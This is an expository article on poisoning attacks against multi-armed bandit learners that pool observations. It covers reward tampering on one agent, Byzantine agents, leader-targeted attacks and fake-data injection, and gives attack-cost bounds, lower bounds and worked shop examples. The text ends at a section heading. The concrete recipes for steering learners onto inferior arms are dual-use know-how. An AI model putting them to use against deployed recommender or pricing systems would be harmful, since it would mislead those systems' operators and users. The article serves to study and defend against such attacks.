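# Poisoning attacks on cooperative, multi-agent and federated bandit learners

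## How bandit learners pool their observations and where an adversary can interfere

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among K options, or arms, without knowing how rewarding each one is. In each round, it picks one arm and sees a random reward from that arm, but not what the other arms would have given. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines (one-armed bandits) that look identical but pay out at different rates. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, traces the problem to the design of medical trials and lists ad placement, pricing and recommender systems among its current uses.

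In many of these systems, several learners choose among the same options at the same time, and they find the best option sooner if they pool their observations. But when they pool, a false observation at one learner can change what the others choose. An adversary can alter the rewards a learner sees, add a learner that sends false reports, or tamper with messages between learners. The harm an adversary can do, and the effort it takes, depend on what the learners send and which learners receive it.

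*Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2022) uses an online shop as an example. The shop runs M servers. Each server shows each of its visitors one of K products, and the reward is 1 if the visitor buys it and 0 otherwise.

### One server on its own

Suppose a single server chooses which of two products to show each visitor. Product A sells to 30% of the visitors who see it and product B to 20%, but the server doesn't know these rates at the start. If it always shows whichever product has sold better so far, a few early visitors who don't buy A can cause it to stop showing A for good. If it keeps testing both equally, it shows the worse product to half its visitors.

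Regret is the reward that the server loses by not always showing the best product. Write $\mu_k$ for the average reward of arm k, $\mu^*$ for the highest of these averages, $\Delta_k=\mu^*-\mu_k$ for the gap between them, $k_t$ for the arm picked in round t, and $N_k(T)$ for the number of times the server has picked arm k by round T. Then

$$R(T)=T\mu^*-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{k_t}\Big]=\sum_{k}\Delta_k\,\mathbb{E}[N_k(T)].$$

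The right-hand form is the useful one. To bound regret, it is enough to count how often the learner picks each inferior arm.

The standard solution is the upper confidence bound rule, UCB, in the version that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed. After one try of every arm, the learner picks in round t the arm with the highest value of

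$$\hat\mu_k+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_k}},$$

where $\hat\mu_k$ is the arm's observed average and $N_k$ the number of times the learner has picked it so far. The square root is a margin for ignorance. It shrinks each time the learner picks the arm and creeps upward while the learner leaves the arm alone, so a neglected arm eventually gets another try.

Auer and colleagues proved that UCB picks an inferior arm at most $8\ln T/\Delta_k^2$ times on average, plus a small constant. With a gap of 0.1 and a million visitors, the bound allows about 11,000 showings of product B and 1,100 lost sales, compared with 100,000 lost sales if the server always showed B. Lai and Robbins had already shown in 1985 that regret has to grow at least logarithmically, so later work could improve only the constant. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) credits Garivier and Cappé (2011) with a version of UCB that achieves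 the best possible constant. When the gaps are tiny, the logarithmic bound is too large to be useful, but a second bound, of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$, holds whatever the gaps. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes that rate as optimal up to logarithmic factors.

UCB gathers little data about the arms it rejects. Over a million rounds, it rejects a product based on only a few thousand observations, so an adversary who can falsify those observations can choose which product it rejects.

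### What a group gains

If M servers each run UCB alone, together they lose on the order of $MK\log T$. If they share all their observations, their total loss falls to about $K\log T$, as Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits*. (Both expressions treat the gaps as constants.) Sharing helps because the number of observations needed to reject product B depends on B's gap and hardly at all on which server collects them, so servers that pool their counts need to collect those observations only once. For ten servers with a million visitors each, the bound of Auer and colleagues gives roughly 11,000 lost sales if they work separately and, as a rough estimate, 1,300 if they behave like one learner with ten million visitors.

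This calculation assumes that every server can show every product, which is called the same-arms setting. In the different-arms setting, each agent has its own subset of arms, and its regret is measured against the best arm in that subset. In both settings, two agents can pick the same arm in the same round, and each receives an independent reward. A separate literature studies collisions, where agents that pick the same arm reduce each other's rewards.

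Agents that share with only some of the others get part of the benefit of full sharing. *When to Call Your Neighbor?* (2021) considers agents on a network who send every reward to their direct neighbours, and bounds the team's regret by a term of order $K\bar\chi\log T$ plus a term of order $KM$ that does not grow with time. $\bar\chi$ is the smallest number of fully connected clusters that the network can be divided into. It equals 1 when all agents communicate with each other and $M$ when none do, so the bound recovers the two extremes above.

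### What the agents send, and to whom

*Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of message. An agent can send each reward with the arm that produced it, and the receivers treat it as their own observation. It can send running totals, which are the number of tries and the sum of rewards for each arm, and the group uses them to compute shared averages. Or it can send an arm recommendation, which names the arm it estimates to be best and carries no reward data. Where rewards follow a formula, such as a weighted sum of a product's features, agents can instead exchange model parameters, which are the formula's fitted weights.

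One reason to prefer the leaner messages is that they use less bandwidth. Broadcasting every reward takes on the order of $MT$ messages. In *Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits*, Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues (2023) reduce this to order $KM\log(1/\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap, so the number of messages does not grow with $T$. Their agents synchronise only when a local estimate drifts too far from the last common average.

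In the simplest arrangement, every agent is linked to every other, and all agents share the exploration. In leader-follower schemes, one agent does nearly all the exploration and the rest copy its conclusions. *One More Step Towards Reality* (2021) extends this idea to a network with several leaders. Each leader runs UCB, and each follower repeats its leader's choice after a delay equal to the number of links between them.

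On a general graph, agents communicate only with their neighbours. Vial and colleagues describe a family of algorithms in which each agent is permanently assigned about $K/M$ arms and occasionally asks a random neighbour to recommend an arm. The agent assigned the best arm eventually identifies it, and the recommendation then spreads from neighbour to neighbour across the graph. After that, each agent only has to compare its assigned arms and the recommended one, so its long-run regret is of order $(K/M)\log T$.

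In the federated version, learners communicate through a central server. *Federated Multi-Armed Bandits Under Byzantine Attacks* (Demirel, Yildirim and Tekin, 2022) describes a model in which the server asks its clients to test every remaining arm a set number of times. Each client returns only its average rewards, and the server combines the reports, drops the arms that look bad and starts the next phase. Each client's true averages are noisy copies of the global ones, so the best arm may differ between clients. The outcome depends on how the server combines the reports. A robust average such as a median can withstand a minority of false reports, but a plain average cannot.

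### The attack on a single learner

The work on groups builds on a result about one learner. Jun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, placed an attacker between the environment and a UCB learner. The attacker sees which arm the learner picks and what reward comes back, and can change the reward before the learner sees it. It wants the learner to settle on an inferior target arm, and it does not know the true averages. It leaves the target's rewards alone. Whenever the learner picks another arm k, the attacker subtracts just enough to ensure

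$$\hat\mu_k\le\hat\mu_{\text{target}}-2w-\Delta_0,$$

where $w$ is the width of a confidence band around the target's average and $\Delta_0$ is a constant of the attacker's choosing. Arm k now looks worse than the target by at least $\Delta_0$, with high probability, and UCB returns to it only when the margin for ignorance has grown enough to cover that difference. This happens at most $2+(9\sigma^2/\Delta_0^2)\log T$ times, with $\sigma$ the noise level of the rewards. Each visit costs the attacker, on average, about the arm's true gap plus $\Delta_0$ and a noise term, so the total cost is of order $\log T$ while the learner chooses the target almost always. In a simulation with two arms and ten million rounds, the learner under attack chose the target in all but 2 rounds. Without the attack it chose that arm 156 times.

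Jun and colleagues had already shown that an attacker who knows T in advance can keep the total change to the rewards to order $\sqrt{\log T}$. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Shiliang Zuo, 2020) removed that condition. Its attack enlarges the demanded difference by a factor of 1.1 at every visit to a rejected arm, so the learner returns to that arm only about $\log\log T$ times. Zuo also proved that no attack on UCB can succeed with a much smaller total change. A learner that explores at random is somewhat harder to steer. Against ε-greedy, which picks a random arm in a small and shrinking share of rounds, the total change must be of order $\log T$ because the attacker cannot stop the random visits. These attacks assume that the attacker can subtract any amount from a reward, which is impossible in a shop where the reward is 0 or 1. Jun and colleagues left bounded rewards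 for later analysis.

### Three ways into a group, and what the adversary wants

The first way to interfere is to alter the rewards of an agent in the group, using the attack just described. Jun and colleagues point out that large systems often choose arms, collect rewards and update the learner in separate modules, so rewards can be changed between them. Click fraud and fake reviews alter rewards from outside the system. The attacked agent still follows its algorithm and accurately reports what it saw, which makes its messages hard to fault. In Zuo and colleagues' threat model, the adversary observes every agent's rewards but alters only those of a few chosen agents. They show that when all agents have the same arms, attacking one agent can be enough to steer the whole group.

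The adversary may instead fully control an agent. This malicious agent, called a Byzantine agent in distributed computing, can pick any arm and send any message, including different messages to different neighbours. In the shop, it might be a failed server. On a restaurant-review site, where diners are the agents and restaurants are the arms, it is a spammer who recommends bad restaurants.

The third way an adversary can interfere is by altering messages in transit, even when the sender and receiver are both honest and the sender's own data are clean. *One More Step Towards Reality* includes this case in its study of cooperation over imperfect links. Authenticating messages would help against this attack, but not against an honest agent with false rewards or a malicious agent with a valid signature.

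The adversary's goal also varies. Jun and colleagues list forcing the learner onto a target arm, keeping it off one, raising its regret, or making it name the wrong arm as best at the end. A target-arm attack succeeds when the learners choose the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds. If the target is inferior, this also causes linear regret, but an adversary who wants only linear regret doesn't need the learners to choose any particular bad arm. An attack is efficient if it produces linear regret while the total manipulation grows more slowly than T. Inflating the target's rewards fails this test because the adversary would have to alter rewards in nearly every round, so an efficient attack lowers the other arms' rewards instead.

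### Measuring the adversary's strength

The measure of reward tampering is the sum of absolute changes to rewards over all rounds. Papers about attacks call this the attack cost and prove that it can be small. Papers about defences cap it with a corruption budget $C$ and prove how regret grows with $C$. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) adapts an earlier result that if a learner has regret $R(T)$ when nobody interferes, some attack with a cost of order $R(T)$ forces linear regret on it. Some attack with logarithmic cost can therefore force linear regret on any learner whose regret is otherwise logarithmic, and a learner that withstands larger budgets must have higher regret when nobody interferes.

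How much an adversary must corrupt depends on when it acts. Wang and colleagues distinguish an adversary who alters a reward after seeing the learner's choice from one who must act before it. To steer a UCB server away from the best product, the first kind alters a reward only when the server shows that product, which soon becomes rare. The second kind can't see when the product will be shown, so it has to alter the product's reward in every round, and its total corruption grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. For this second kind, the corruption in each round is also measured as the largest change to any arm's reward, whether or not the learner picked that arm.

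So the same budget $C$ can pose quite different threats, depending on when the adversary moves. If the learner knows the budget, the late mover can add regret of order $KC$ and the early mover only of order $C$. If the learner does not know it, the best additive guarantee Wang and colleagues obtain against the late mover is of order $\sqrt{KT}+KC^2$ up to logarithms, and a budget of order $\sqrt T$ is then enough to make the algorithm fail. The late mover sees the learner's choices, so randomising them protects only against the early mover, who has to guess. Among the papers on groups, Shi's adversary moves late, while the adversary in *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2025) moves early. Both papers measure tampering as the total over all agents.

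Malicious agents are usually measured by their number B, against H honest ones, or by their fraction α. Hu and colleagues assume that fewer than half of any honest agent's neighbours are malicious and that the algorithm knows an upper bound on this share. They remark that malicious agents act as if they had an infinite corruption budget. This is true of their messages, but they cannot alter the rewards that an honest agent collects itself. An honest agent can therefore ignore its neighbours and get the $K\log T$ regret of working alone, so lying neighbours can remove the gain from cooperation but cannot do further harm to an agent prepared to distrust them. An agent whose own rewards are tampered with does not have this option.

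### Converting between individual and team regret

Some papers bound each agent's regret, and others bound the team's total. If the agents share the exploration evenly, multiplying or dividing by M, the number of agents, converts one bound into the other. If they don't, dividing the team's total by M can give a badly misleading picture of an individual agent's regret, as Yang and colleagues stress for leaders.

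| Arrangement | Team regret | Regret of the worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|
| M agents working alone | $MK\log T$ | $K\log T$ |
| All agents share and explore equally | $K\log T$ | $(K/M)\log T$ |
| One leader explores, the rest follow | $K\log T$ | $K\log T$, borne by the leader |

The last two rows have the same team regret, but in a swarm of drones, the example Yang and colleagues give, it matters a great deal whether one drone makes all the errors. In every case, team regret is at most M times the worst-off agent's regret, and no agent's regret exceeds the team's.

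The corruption term converts in the same way. Hu and colleagues quote a bound by Ghaffari and colleagues (2024) as $C/M+K\ln^2 T/(M\Delta)$ for each agent, which becomes $C+K\ln^2 T/\Delta$ for the team. Comparing the per-agent bound with another paper's team bound would make the algorithm look M times more robust than it is. When some agents are malicious, the sum covers only the honest ones, so the factor is H instead of M. The conversion also affects terms that do not grow with T. The individual bounds that Vial and colleagues discuss include an extra term that is polynomial in K, the number of agents and $1/\Delta$. Summing multiplies this term by H, and over a short horizon it can exceed the logarithmic part.

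Linear team regret can overstate an attack's success, because when the number of agents M is fixed, a single agent with linear regret is enough to produce it. Measuring how far an attack reaches requires counting the agents that individually suffer linear regret, as Zuo and colleagues do in the different-arms setting.

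## Steering a whole group by altering one agent's rewards

When all agents have the same arms and share every reward, an attacker who alters one agent's rewards can give every agent linear regret. Zuo and colleagues proved this in 2023 for the CO-UCB learner, and their bound on the total change to rewards does not depend on the number of agents. But the bound does not separately limit the size of each change, which has to be very large in a large group.

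CO-UCB comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Bandits with Heterogeneous Agents*. Each agent broadcasts every reward it receives, treats the other agents' rewards as its own data, and picks the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_t(k)+\sqrt{\frac{a\log t}{2\,n_t(k)}}.$$

Here $n_t(k)$ is the number of times the whole group has picked arm k by round t, and $\hat\mu_t(k)$ is the average reward from those picks. The confidence parameter $a$, which must exceed 2, sets the width of the margin. In the original design, agents may act at different speeds and receive messages late. Zuo and colleagues leave out both complications, so all M agents have the same data in every round and choose the same arm unless there is a tie. The group behaves like one UCB learner that takes M samples at a time.

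### The attack, round by round

The attacker applies the method of Jun and colleagues to the group's pooled averages. It sees every agent's choices and rewards but alters those of only one agent, and any agent will do. When the group picks a non-target arm k, the attacker looks at the M new rewards, works out what arm k's pooled average is about to become, and subtracts just enough from its one agent's reward to ensure

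$$\hat\mu_t(k)\le\hat\mu_t(\text{target})-2\beta\big(n_t(\text{target})\big)-\Delta_0.$$

The agent then broadcasts the altered reward, and the others add it to their averages. As in the attack on a single learner, the attacker chooses the margin $\Delta_0$. The other term uses the width of a confidence band after N observations,

$$\beta(N)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{\pi^2KN^2}{3\delta}},$$

which is wide enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every arm's untampered average stays within $\beta$ of its true average in every round.

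To see why this keeps the group away from arm k, suppose the group returns to it in round t. Nobody has picked k since the last visit, so its pooled average is still where the attacker left it. The target's average may have moved in the meantime. But it was within $\beta$ of the true value then and is within $\beta$ of it now, so it cannot have fallen by more than $2\beta$. The target's average is therefore still at least $\Delta_0$ above arm k's. Since the group chose k anyway, k's margin for ignorance must have made up the difference:

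$$\sqrt{\frac{a\log t}{2n(k)}}\;\ge\;\Delta_0+\sqrt{\frac{a\log t}{2n(\text{target})}}\;>\;\Delta_0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n(k)<\frac{a\log t}{2\Delta_0^2}.$$

Let $d_k$ be the amount by which arm k's true average exceeds the target's. After n pulls of arm k, the attacker has lowered the average of those n rewards from about $\mu_k$ to about $\mu_{\text{target}}-\Delta_0$, so it has subtracted roughly $n(d_k+\Delta_0)$ in total, regardless of which of the rewards it altered.

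### Theorem 1 in numbers

Zuo and colleagues take the worst arm as the target, because that costs the attacker most. Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the group picks the target at least

$$MT-(K-1)\,\frac{a\log T}{2\Delta_0^2}$$

times, while the attack cost is at most

$$\frac{a\log T}{2\Delta_0^2}\sum_{k\ne\text{target}}(d_k+\Delta_0)$$

plus a term for sampling noise, of order $(K/\Delta_0)\sqrt{\log T\,\log\log T}$. With the gaps and $\Delta_0$ fixed, the cost is of order $K\log T$, and M does not appear in it.

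The theorem as printed has T where the first expression here has MT, but the group makes MT pulls in all, and the proof in the appendix ends with MT. The difference matters for the values Zuo and colleagues use in their experiments on agents with different arms: 20 arms, 20 agents, 100,000 rounds, $a=10$ and $\Delta_0=0.05$. The bound then allows about 23,000 pulls of each non-target arm, or 437,000 in all, so the target gets at least 78% of the 2 million pulls. With T instead of MT, the guaranteed number of target pulls would be minus 337,000.

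Even when read correctly, the bound is weak at these settings. If the other arms' rewards exceed the target arm's by 2.5 on average, the bound on the attack cost is about 1.16 million, or 0.58 per pull by the group. An attack cost that grows logarithmically in T can therefore still be large at 100,000 rounds.

The attacker can greatly lower the bound on the cost by choosing a larger $\Delta_0$, because the number of pulls falls as $1/\Delta_0^2$ while the amount subtracted per pull rises only linearly. The table uses $a=4$, as in Zuo and colleagues' same-arms experiments, and $\delta=0.1$, with the other numbers unchanged. The last column omits the confidence terms.

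| Margin $\Delta_0$ | Pulls of each non-target arm | Share of all pulls that miss the target | Bound on attack cost | Size of one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9,210 | 8.7% | 472,000 | about 51 |
| 0.1 | 2,303 | 2.2% | 126,000 | about 52 |
| 0.5 | 92 | 0.09% | 7,300 | about 60 |
| 1.07 | 20 | 0.02% | 2,200 | about 71 |

In the last row, all 20 agents try each non-target arm together for one round and never return to it. At $\Delta_0=0.1$, the attacker's total change to the rewards is less than a fiftieth as large, and each change is only about a third larger. But a change of 50 or 70 is huge for arms whose average rewards lie between 0 and 5.

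### What "independent of M" leaves out

The changes are so large because each visit to arm k adds M rewards to the pool and the attacker controls only one of them. To lower the average of all M by $d_k+\Delta_0$, the attacker has to lower that one reward by about $M(d_k+\Delta_0)$. A bigger group reaches the limit on pulls in fewer visits, so the attacker makes proportionally fewer and larger changes, and their combined size stays the same. With a gap of 2.5 and $\Delta_0=0.1$, steering one learner away from an arm takes about 2,300 changes of 2.6 each. Steering 20 agents takes 115 changes of 52 each, and steering 2,300 agents takes a single change of about 6,000.

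Beyond that size, the total does grow with M. The proof bounds the group's pulls just before a visit and omits the M pulls that the visit adds, so the limit should be $a\log T/(2\Delta_0^2)+M$. If 10,000 agents all try arm k in the same round, the attack cost of the first visit alone is about 26,000, roughly four times the theorem's bound for that arm over all rounds. The corrected cost is of order $K(\log T+M)$ when the gaps and $\Delta_0$ are constants. Theorem 1 describes a group of 20 fairly well, because the extra pulls hardly matter at that size, but it does not describe a very large group well.

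The attack also needs the agents to choose the same arm in each round. If messages arrive late, as Yang, Chen and colleagues allow, some agents may try arm k when the attacked agent does not, and their clean rewards pull the average back up before the attacker can act. This becomes the main difficulty when agents have different arms. The attacker must also see all M rewards in a round before altering the attacked agent's reward, which is a strong assumption for someone who has broken into one server.

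### Bounded rewards and outlier checks

Yang, Chen and colleagues designed CO-UCB for rewards of 0 or 1. With such rewards, the attack as described is impossible, because the attacker can do no more than turn its agent's 1s into 0s. If all M agents pick arm k together, this lowers the pooled average from $\mu_k$ to $\frac{M-1}{M}\mu_k$. One agent can therefore hide a gap of at most $\mu_k/M$.

In the online shop, product A sells to 30% of visitors and product B to 20%. An attacker who controls the sales records of one server in a group of two can make A appear to sell to only 15%, so the group favors B. With three servers, A and B look equally good. With 20, A still appears to sell to 28.5%, and the attack fails. The attacker would have to alter the records of at least seven of the 20 servers to push A's average below B's, and ten to get a useful margin of 5 percentage points. Inflating B's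 sales instead would require tampering in nearly every round.

So with bounded rewards, the number of agents to attack grows in proportion to M, even though the total amount of tampering need not grow. An attacker with access to all 20 servers could record every sale of A as a non-sale. The pooled learner would then stop showing A after about as many showings as a single learner would need, and the attacker would change the reward by 0.3 per showing on average.

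A lone learner has no clean data from others, and bounds on rewards protect it much less. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studied rewards between 0 and 1 and an attacker who overwrites every non-target reward with 0, which requires no calculation. This attack makes any learner with logarithmic regret pick the target in a constant share of rounds, with an expected total change of order $\log T$, as long as the target's average reward is above 0.

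If the target's average reward is at or near the bottom of the range, an attacker cannot make the other arms look clearly worse and has to improve the target's record too. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of fake records needed to attack a single UCB learner that starts from a log of past data, when the attacker can add records to the log before learning begins. With the target near the bottom of the range, the attacker needs on the order of $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$ fake records, and an optimal attack uses two thirds of them to raise the target's average. This number is still sublinear in $T$, but it is much larger than $K\log T$. With 20 arms and 100,000 rounds, the two expressions come to about 13,000 and 230, before constants.

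Fake records might also get an attacker around the problem of the $M-1$ clean samples. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) object to the usual threat model because a real system would filter out or flag rewards outside the valid range. Their attacker leaves genuine rewards alone and adds fake ones within that range, for any arm. Against a single UCB learner, it waits until an arm has a logarithmic number of observations, then inserts enough minimum-value records to bring that arm's average below the target arm's. To lower A's sale rate from 30% to 15%, for example, it needs one fake non-sale for each genuine showing. They prove this only for single learners. The same attack would work on a group that pools its records, provided the group accepts more than one record per agent per round. If it accepted only one, the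 attacker would again control a $1/M$ share of the records.

When rewards have no natural range, as with revenue or response time, a group can also notice the attack by comparing its agents' reports. In the round when the attacked agent reports a reward 50 below normal, 19 other agents report ordinary rewards from the same arm. A lone learner has no such comparison, so a steadily altered arm looks to it like an arm with a low average. CO-UCB never makes the comparison, because it averages everything it receives. An attacker worried about detection can spread the tampering over more agents, with changes of $\frac{M}{m}(d_k+\Delta_0)$ each if it controls m of them. Learners that discount outlying reports, discussed later among the defences, force the attacker towards this approach.

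### The same-arms experiments

Zuo and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated group of 20 agents with 20 arms over 100,000 rounds. They drew the arms' average rewards at random between 0 and 5, kept the averages at least 0.1 apart, and added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. CO-UCB used $a=4$, and the attacker used $\Delta_0=0.1$. Zuo and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and compared no attack, the attack on one agent, and an attack on all 20 agents.

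Without an attack, the group's average regret per round fell towards zero, and the agents seldom chose the target. Under either attack, they chose the target almost all the time and their regret grew linearly. The two attacks had nearly the same effect and total cost, and each attack's cost per round fell towards zero.

That is good evidence that CO-UCB depends only on the pooled average, and that reaching more agents does not lower the total attack cost. It is weaker evidence that attacking one agent would work in practice, because normally distributed rewards are unbounded and the simulation let the attacker subtract as much as it needed. With gaps of about 2.5, that meant subtracting around 50 at a time, or 500 standard deviations of the noise. The experiment also uses a single group size, so it does not test how the attack cost varies with M.

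### Groups with a leader

The dilution disappears in leader-follower schemes, where the group learns from only one agent. One such scheme is DPE2, which Po-An Wang, Proutiere and colleagues published in 2020. Its leader keeps a list of arms whose optimistic estimates still exceed the average reward of the arm it currently rates best. It tries the arms on the list, and when the list is empty, it updates its estimates and tells the followers what to play.

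Zuo and colleagues analyse a slightly simplified DPE2 that uses the ordinary UCB margin instead of the tighter one. They attack only the leader and maintain the same condition as before, but on the leader's own averages. The leader picks each non-target arm at most $a\log T/(2\Delta_0^2)+1$ times. The followers choose at random for the first K rounds and always pick the target arm after that. The attack cost is the same as in Theorem 1 apart from the extra 1.

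Here the total change the attacker must make to the rewards does not depend on M, because each change has to offset only one sample. With a gap of 2.5 and $\Delta_0=0.1$, the attacker subtracts about 2.6 at a time whether the leader has 19 followers or 19,000. The attack also works when rewards are bounded. If the leader in the shop example records every sale of A as a non-sale, over 100,000 rounds it gives up on A after roughly 1,000 showings (with $a=4$ and a margin of 0.15). About 300 altered sales would be enough to turn every server in the group to the worse product.

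The attacker has to alter the leader's rewards, since the followers' rewards do not enter the leader's estimates. The theorem also holds only after a starting period that gets longer as $\Delta_0$ gets smaller. With 20 arms, this period lasts about 43,000 rounds when $a=4$ and $\Delta_0=0.1$, and more than half a million when $a=10$ and $\Delta_0=0.05$.

### Groups that rarely communicate

CO-UCB sends a message for every reward. Zuo and colleagues tested whether a group that communicates less is harder to mislead, using UCB-TCOM, a learner from *Achieving Near-Optimal Individual Regret & Low Communications in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2023), which they describe as the state of the art for agents with the same arms. Its communication grows only as $\log\log T$. All agents choose the same arm for many rounds in a row and report only when the group's number of samples of that arm has grown by a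 fixed factor, here called g. They then update their shared averages together.

The averages that the agents use are out of date during each run of rounds, so the attacker has to track what the pooled average would be if the agents updated immediately. It alters the attacked agent's rewards so that the condition holds at every step. When the agents report, the new average of arm k is already below the target's by the required margin.

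The group then picks each non-target arm at most $2g\log T/\Delta_0^2$ times. UCB-TCOM uses the same exploration bonus as CO-UCB with $a=4$, for which the limit is $2\log T/\Delta_0^2$. Rare communication therefore raises the limit by exactly a factor of $g$, because agents finish each run on an arm even if the first few samples would have been enough to make them stop. The leading term of the attack cost rises by the same factor. An attacker would notice this increase, but it doesn't really protect the group.

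| Learner | Whose rewards the attacker alters | Limit on pulls of each non-target arm | Size of one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO-UCB | any one agent's | $a\log T/(2\Delta_0^2)$, plus up to M | $M(d_k+\Delta_0)$ |
| UCB-TCOM | any one agent's | $2g\log T/\Delta_0^2$ | $M(d_k+\Delta_0)$ |
| DPE2, simplified | the leader's | $a\log T/(2\Delta_0^2)+1$ | $d_k+\Delta_0$ |

### Whether a cheaper attack exists

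Zuo and colleagues say they cannot tell whether a cost of $K\log T$ is the best possible, saying that no lower bound on attack cost was known even for a single learner. Such bounds had already been published, in work they cite. A 2020 paper by Shiliang Zuo (not Jinhang Zuo, the first author of the group attack paper) contains one for UCB. Their survey of related work credits Ma and Zhou's *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) with another, for learners designed to cope with arbitrary reward sequences. Ma and Zhou also proved that an attack with sublinear cost can force any such learner onto a target arm, provided the learner's regret is sublinear without an attack.

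The final version of Shiliang Zuo's paper, published in 2024 as *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, gives the bound for UCB with explicit constants. Take two arms with normally distributed rewards, a gap of $\Delta$ and noise $\sigma$. If the attacker spends less than

$$\Delta+0.22\,\sigma\sqrt{\log T}-1,$$

then with probability 0.9 the learner still picks the better arm in more than one round in 26, once T is large enough. The paper also shows that $\sqrt{\log T}$ is the right rate for Thompson sampling, a rule that draws a random plausible value for each arm and picks the highest.

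The attacks that achieve this rate alter rewards far less than the original one. In Shiliang Zuo's simulations with a million rounds, a gap of 1 and noise of 1, the 2018 attack by Jun and colleagues changed rewards by a total of 242 on average, and the new one by 16. The lower bound at those values is 0.8, so the growth rate in T is known, but the constant is still uncertain by a factor of about 20.

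The argument behind the lower bound carries over to groups that share every reward. Consider the last round in which the group picks the target. By then it has picked the target so often that the target's margin is negligible, and arm k's optimistic estimate must be lower than the target's average. The attacker must therefore have pushed arm k's pooled average down by its gap plus its margin, and over $n$ pulls this costs about

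$$n\Big(d_k+\sqrt{\frac{a\log T}{2n}}\Big)=n\,d_k+\sqrt{\tfrac12\,a\,n\log T}.$$

This holds no matter whose rewards the attacker alters. The expression grows with the number of pulls, n, so the attacker wants as few pulls as possible. A single learner has to try each arm once, which gives Shiliang Zuo's rate. A group of M agents that move together tries each arm M times at once, so the attacker must change the rewards of each arm k by a total of at least order $M d_k+\sqrt{M\log T}$.

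An attacker who knows T can reach that level with Zuo and colleagues' method, which sets $\Delta_0=\sqrt{a\log T/(2M)}$ so that a single joint visit is enough. This setting gives the 1.07 in the last row of the table of margins. For a fixed number of agents, the true rate is therefore $\sqrt{\log T}$, lower than the $\log T$ in Theorem 1. An attacker who doesn't know T could probably do nearly as well with Shiliang Zuo's method of raising the margin at every visit, counting joint visits instead of single pulls.

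All of this assumes that the attacker can make rewards arbitrarily low. When rewards must lie between 0 and 1, an arm's average cannot fall below 0, so its exploration bonus eventually makes the learner try it again, whatever rewards it has observed. Rangi and colleagues proved that UCB then picks every arm at least $\log(t/2)$ times by any sufficiently late round $t$, even if an adversary chooses all the rewards, and that an attack on UCB needs tampering of at least order $\log T$ to cause linear regret. The same reasoning applies to pooled counts, so CO-UCB would need to pull each arm about $\frac{a}{2}\log T$ times before it could abandon that arm. Order $\log T$ is therefore the correct rate of tampering for groups with bounded rewards, but in a large group, an attacker who alters only one agent's rewards can then hide only very small gaps between the arms' mean rewards.

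## Attacking groups whose members have different arms

The attack on a group with common arms works because all the agents stop pulling a suppressed arm (one whose average the attacker has pushed down) together, so no clean rewards come in to correct its average. When agents have different arms, some may be unable to stop pulling the suppressed arm. They keep collecting clean rewards from it, which correct the average for every other agent that has the arm. Zuo and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can raise the attack cost from order $\log T$ to order $T$.

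Each agent in this setting has at least two arms, and "its best arm" means the best one in its own set. The agents still run CO-UCB, which Yang, Chen and colleagues designed so that an agent sends each reward only to the agents that also have the arm that produced it. Their example is a set of advertising agents, one per product, that choose from partly overlapping pools of ads.

### An agent that cannot choose the target

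Suppose server 1 in the online shop can show products A, B and C, which sell to 30%, 20% and 10% of visitors. The attacker wants it to show C. Server 2 can show only A and B, so it shows one of them to every visitor, and it sends every outcome to server 1. After 100,000 rounds, server 1 has at least 50,000 records of one of those products from server 2 alone. It will rank that product above C unless the attacker has falsified a good share of the records.

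Proposition 1 of Zuo and colleagues states that any successful target-arm attack on such a pair costs at least $cT$, for some constant $c>0$. The proof adapts Shiliang Zuo's argument for a single learner and looks at the last round in which agent 1 picks the target, arm 3. Let $n_k$ be the number of times the two agents have picked arm k by then, $\Gamma_k$ the total change to arm k's rewards, and i whichever of arms 1 and 2 they have picked more often. Since agent 1 preferred arm 3,

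$$\frac{\Gamma_3}{n_3}+\frac{\Gamma_i}{n_i}\;\ge\;\mu_i-\mu_3-(\text{confidence terms that shrink with time}).$$

If the attack succeeds, agent 1 has picked arm 3 nearly T times, and agent 2 alone has picked arm i about T/2 times or more. These counts are the denominators, and both are proportional to T, so the tampering must be too. The published proof assumes a gap of at least 4 between arms 2 and 3, but any fixed gap is enough once T is large, because the confidence terms shrink to zero.

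The result holds even if the attacker can alter both agents' rewards. In the shop example, the attack that needs the fewest changes suppresses A, which both servers can give up, and then erases about half of B's sales on server 2 for as long as the attack lasts. Over 100,000 rounds, it erases roughly 10,000 sales, compared with about 300 in the leader-follower example. Inflating C's sales would take about as many changes, because genuine records of C would keep diluting the fake ones, as Zeng and colleagues note for a single learner.

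But the attacker can still hurt both servers with little corruption by suppressing A and leaving B alone. Both servers then show B and lose one sale for every ten visitors. Zuo and colleagues therefore drop the goal of making these groups pull a target arm, and ask how many agents an attacker can force into linear regret with a sublinear amount of corruption.

### When one agent's fallback is another's best arm

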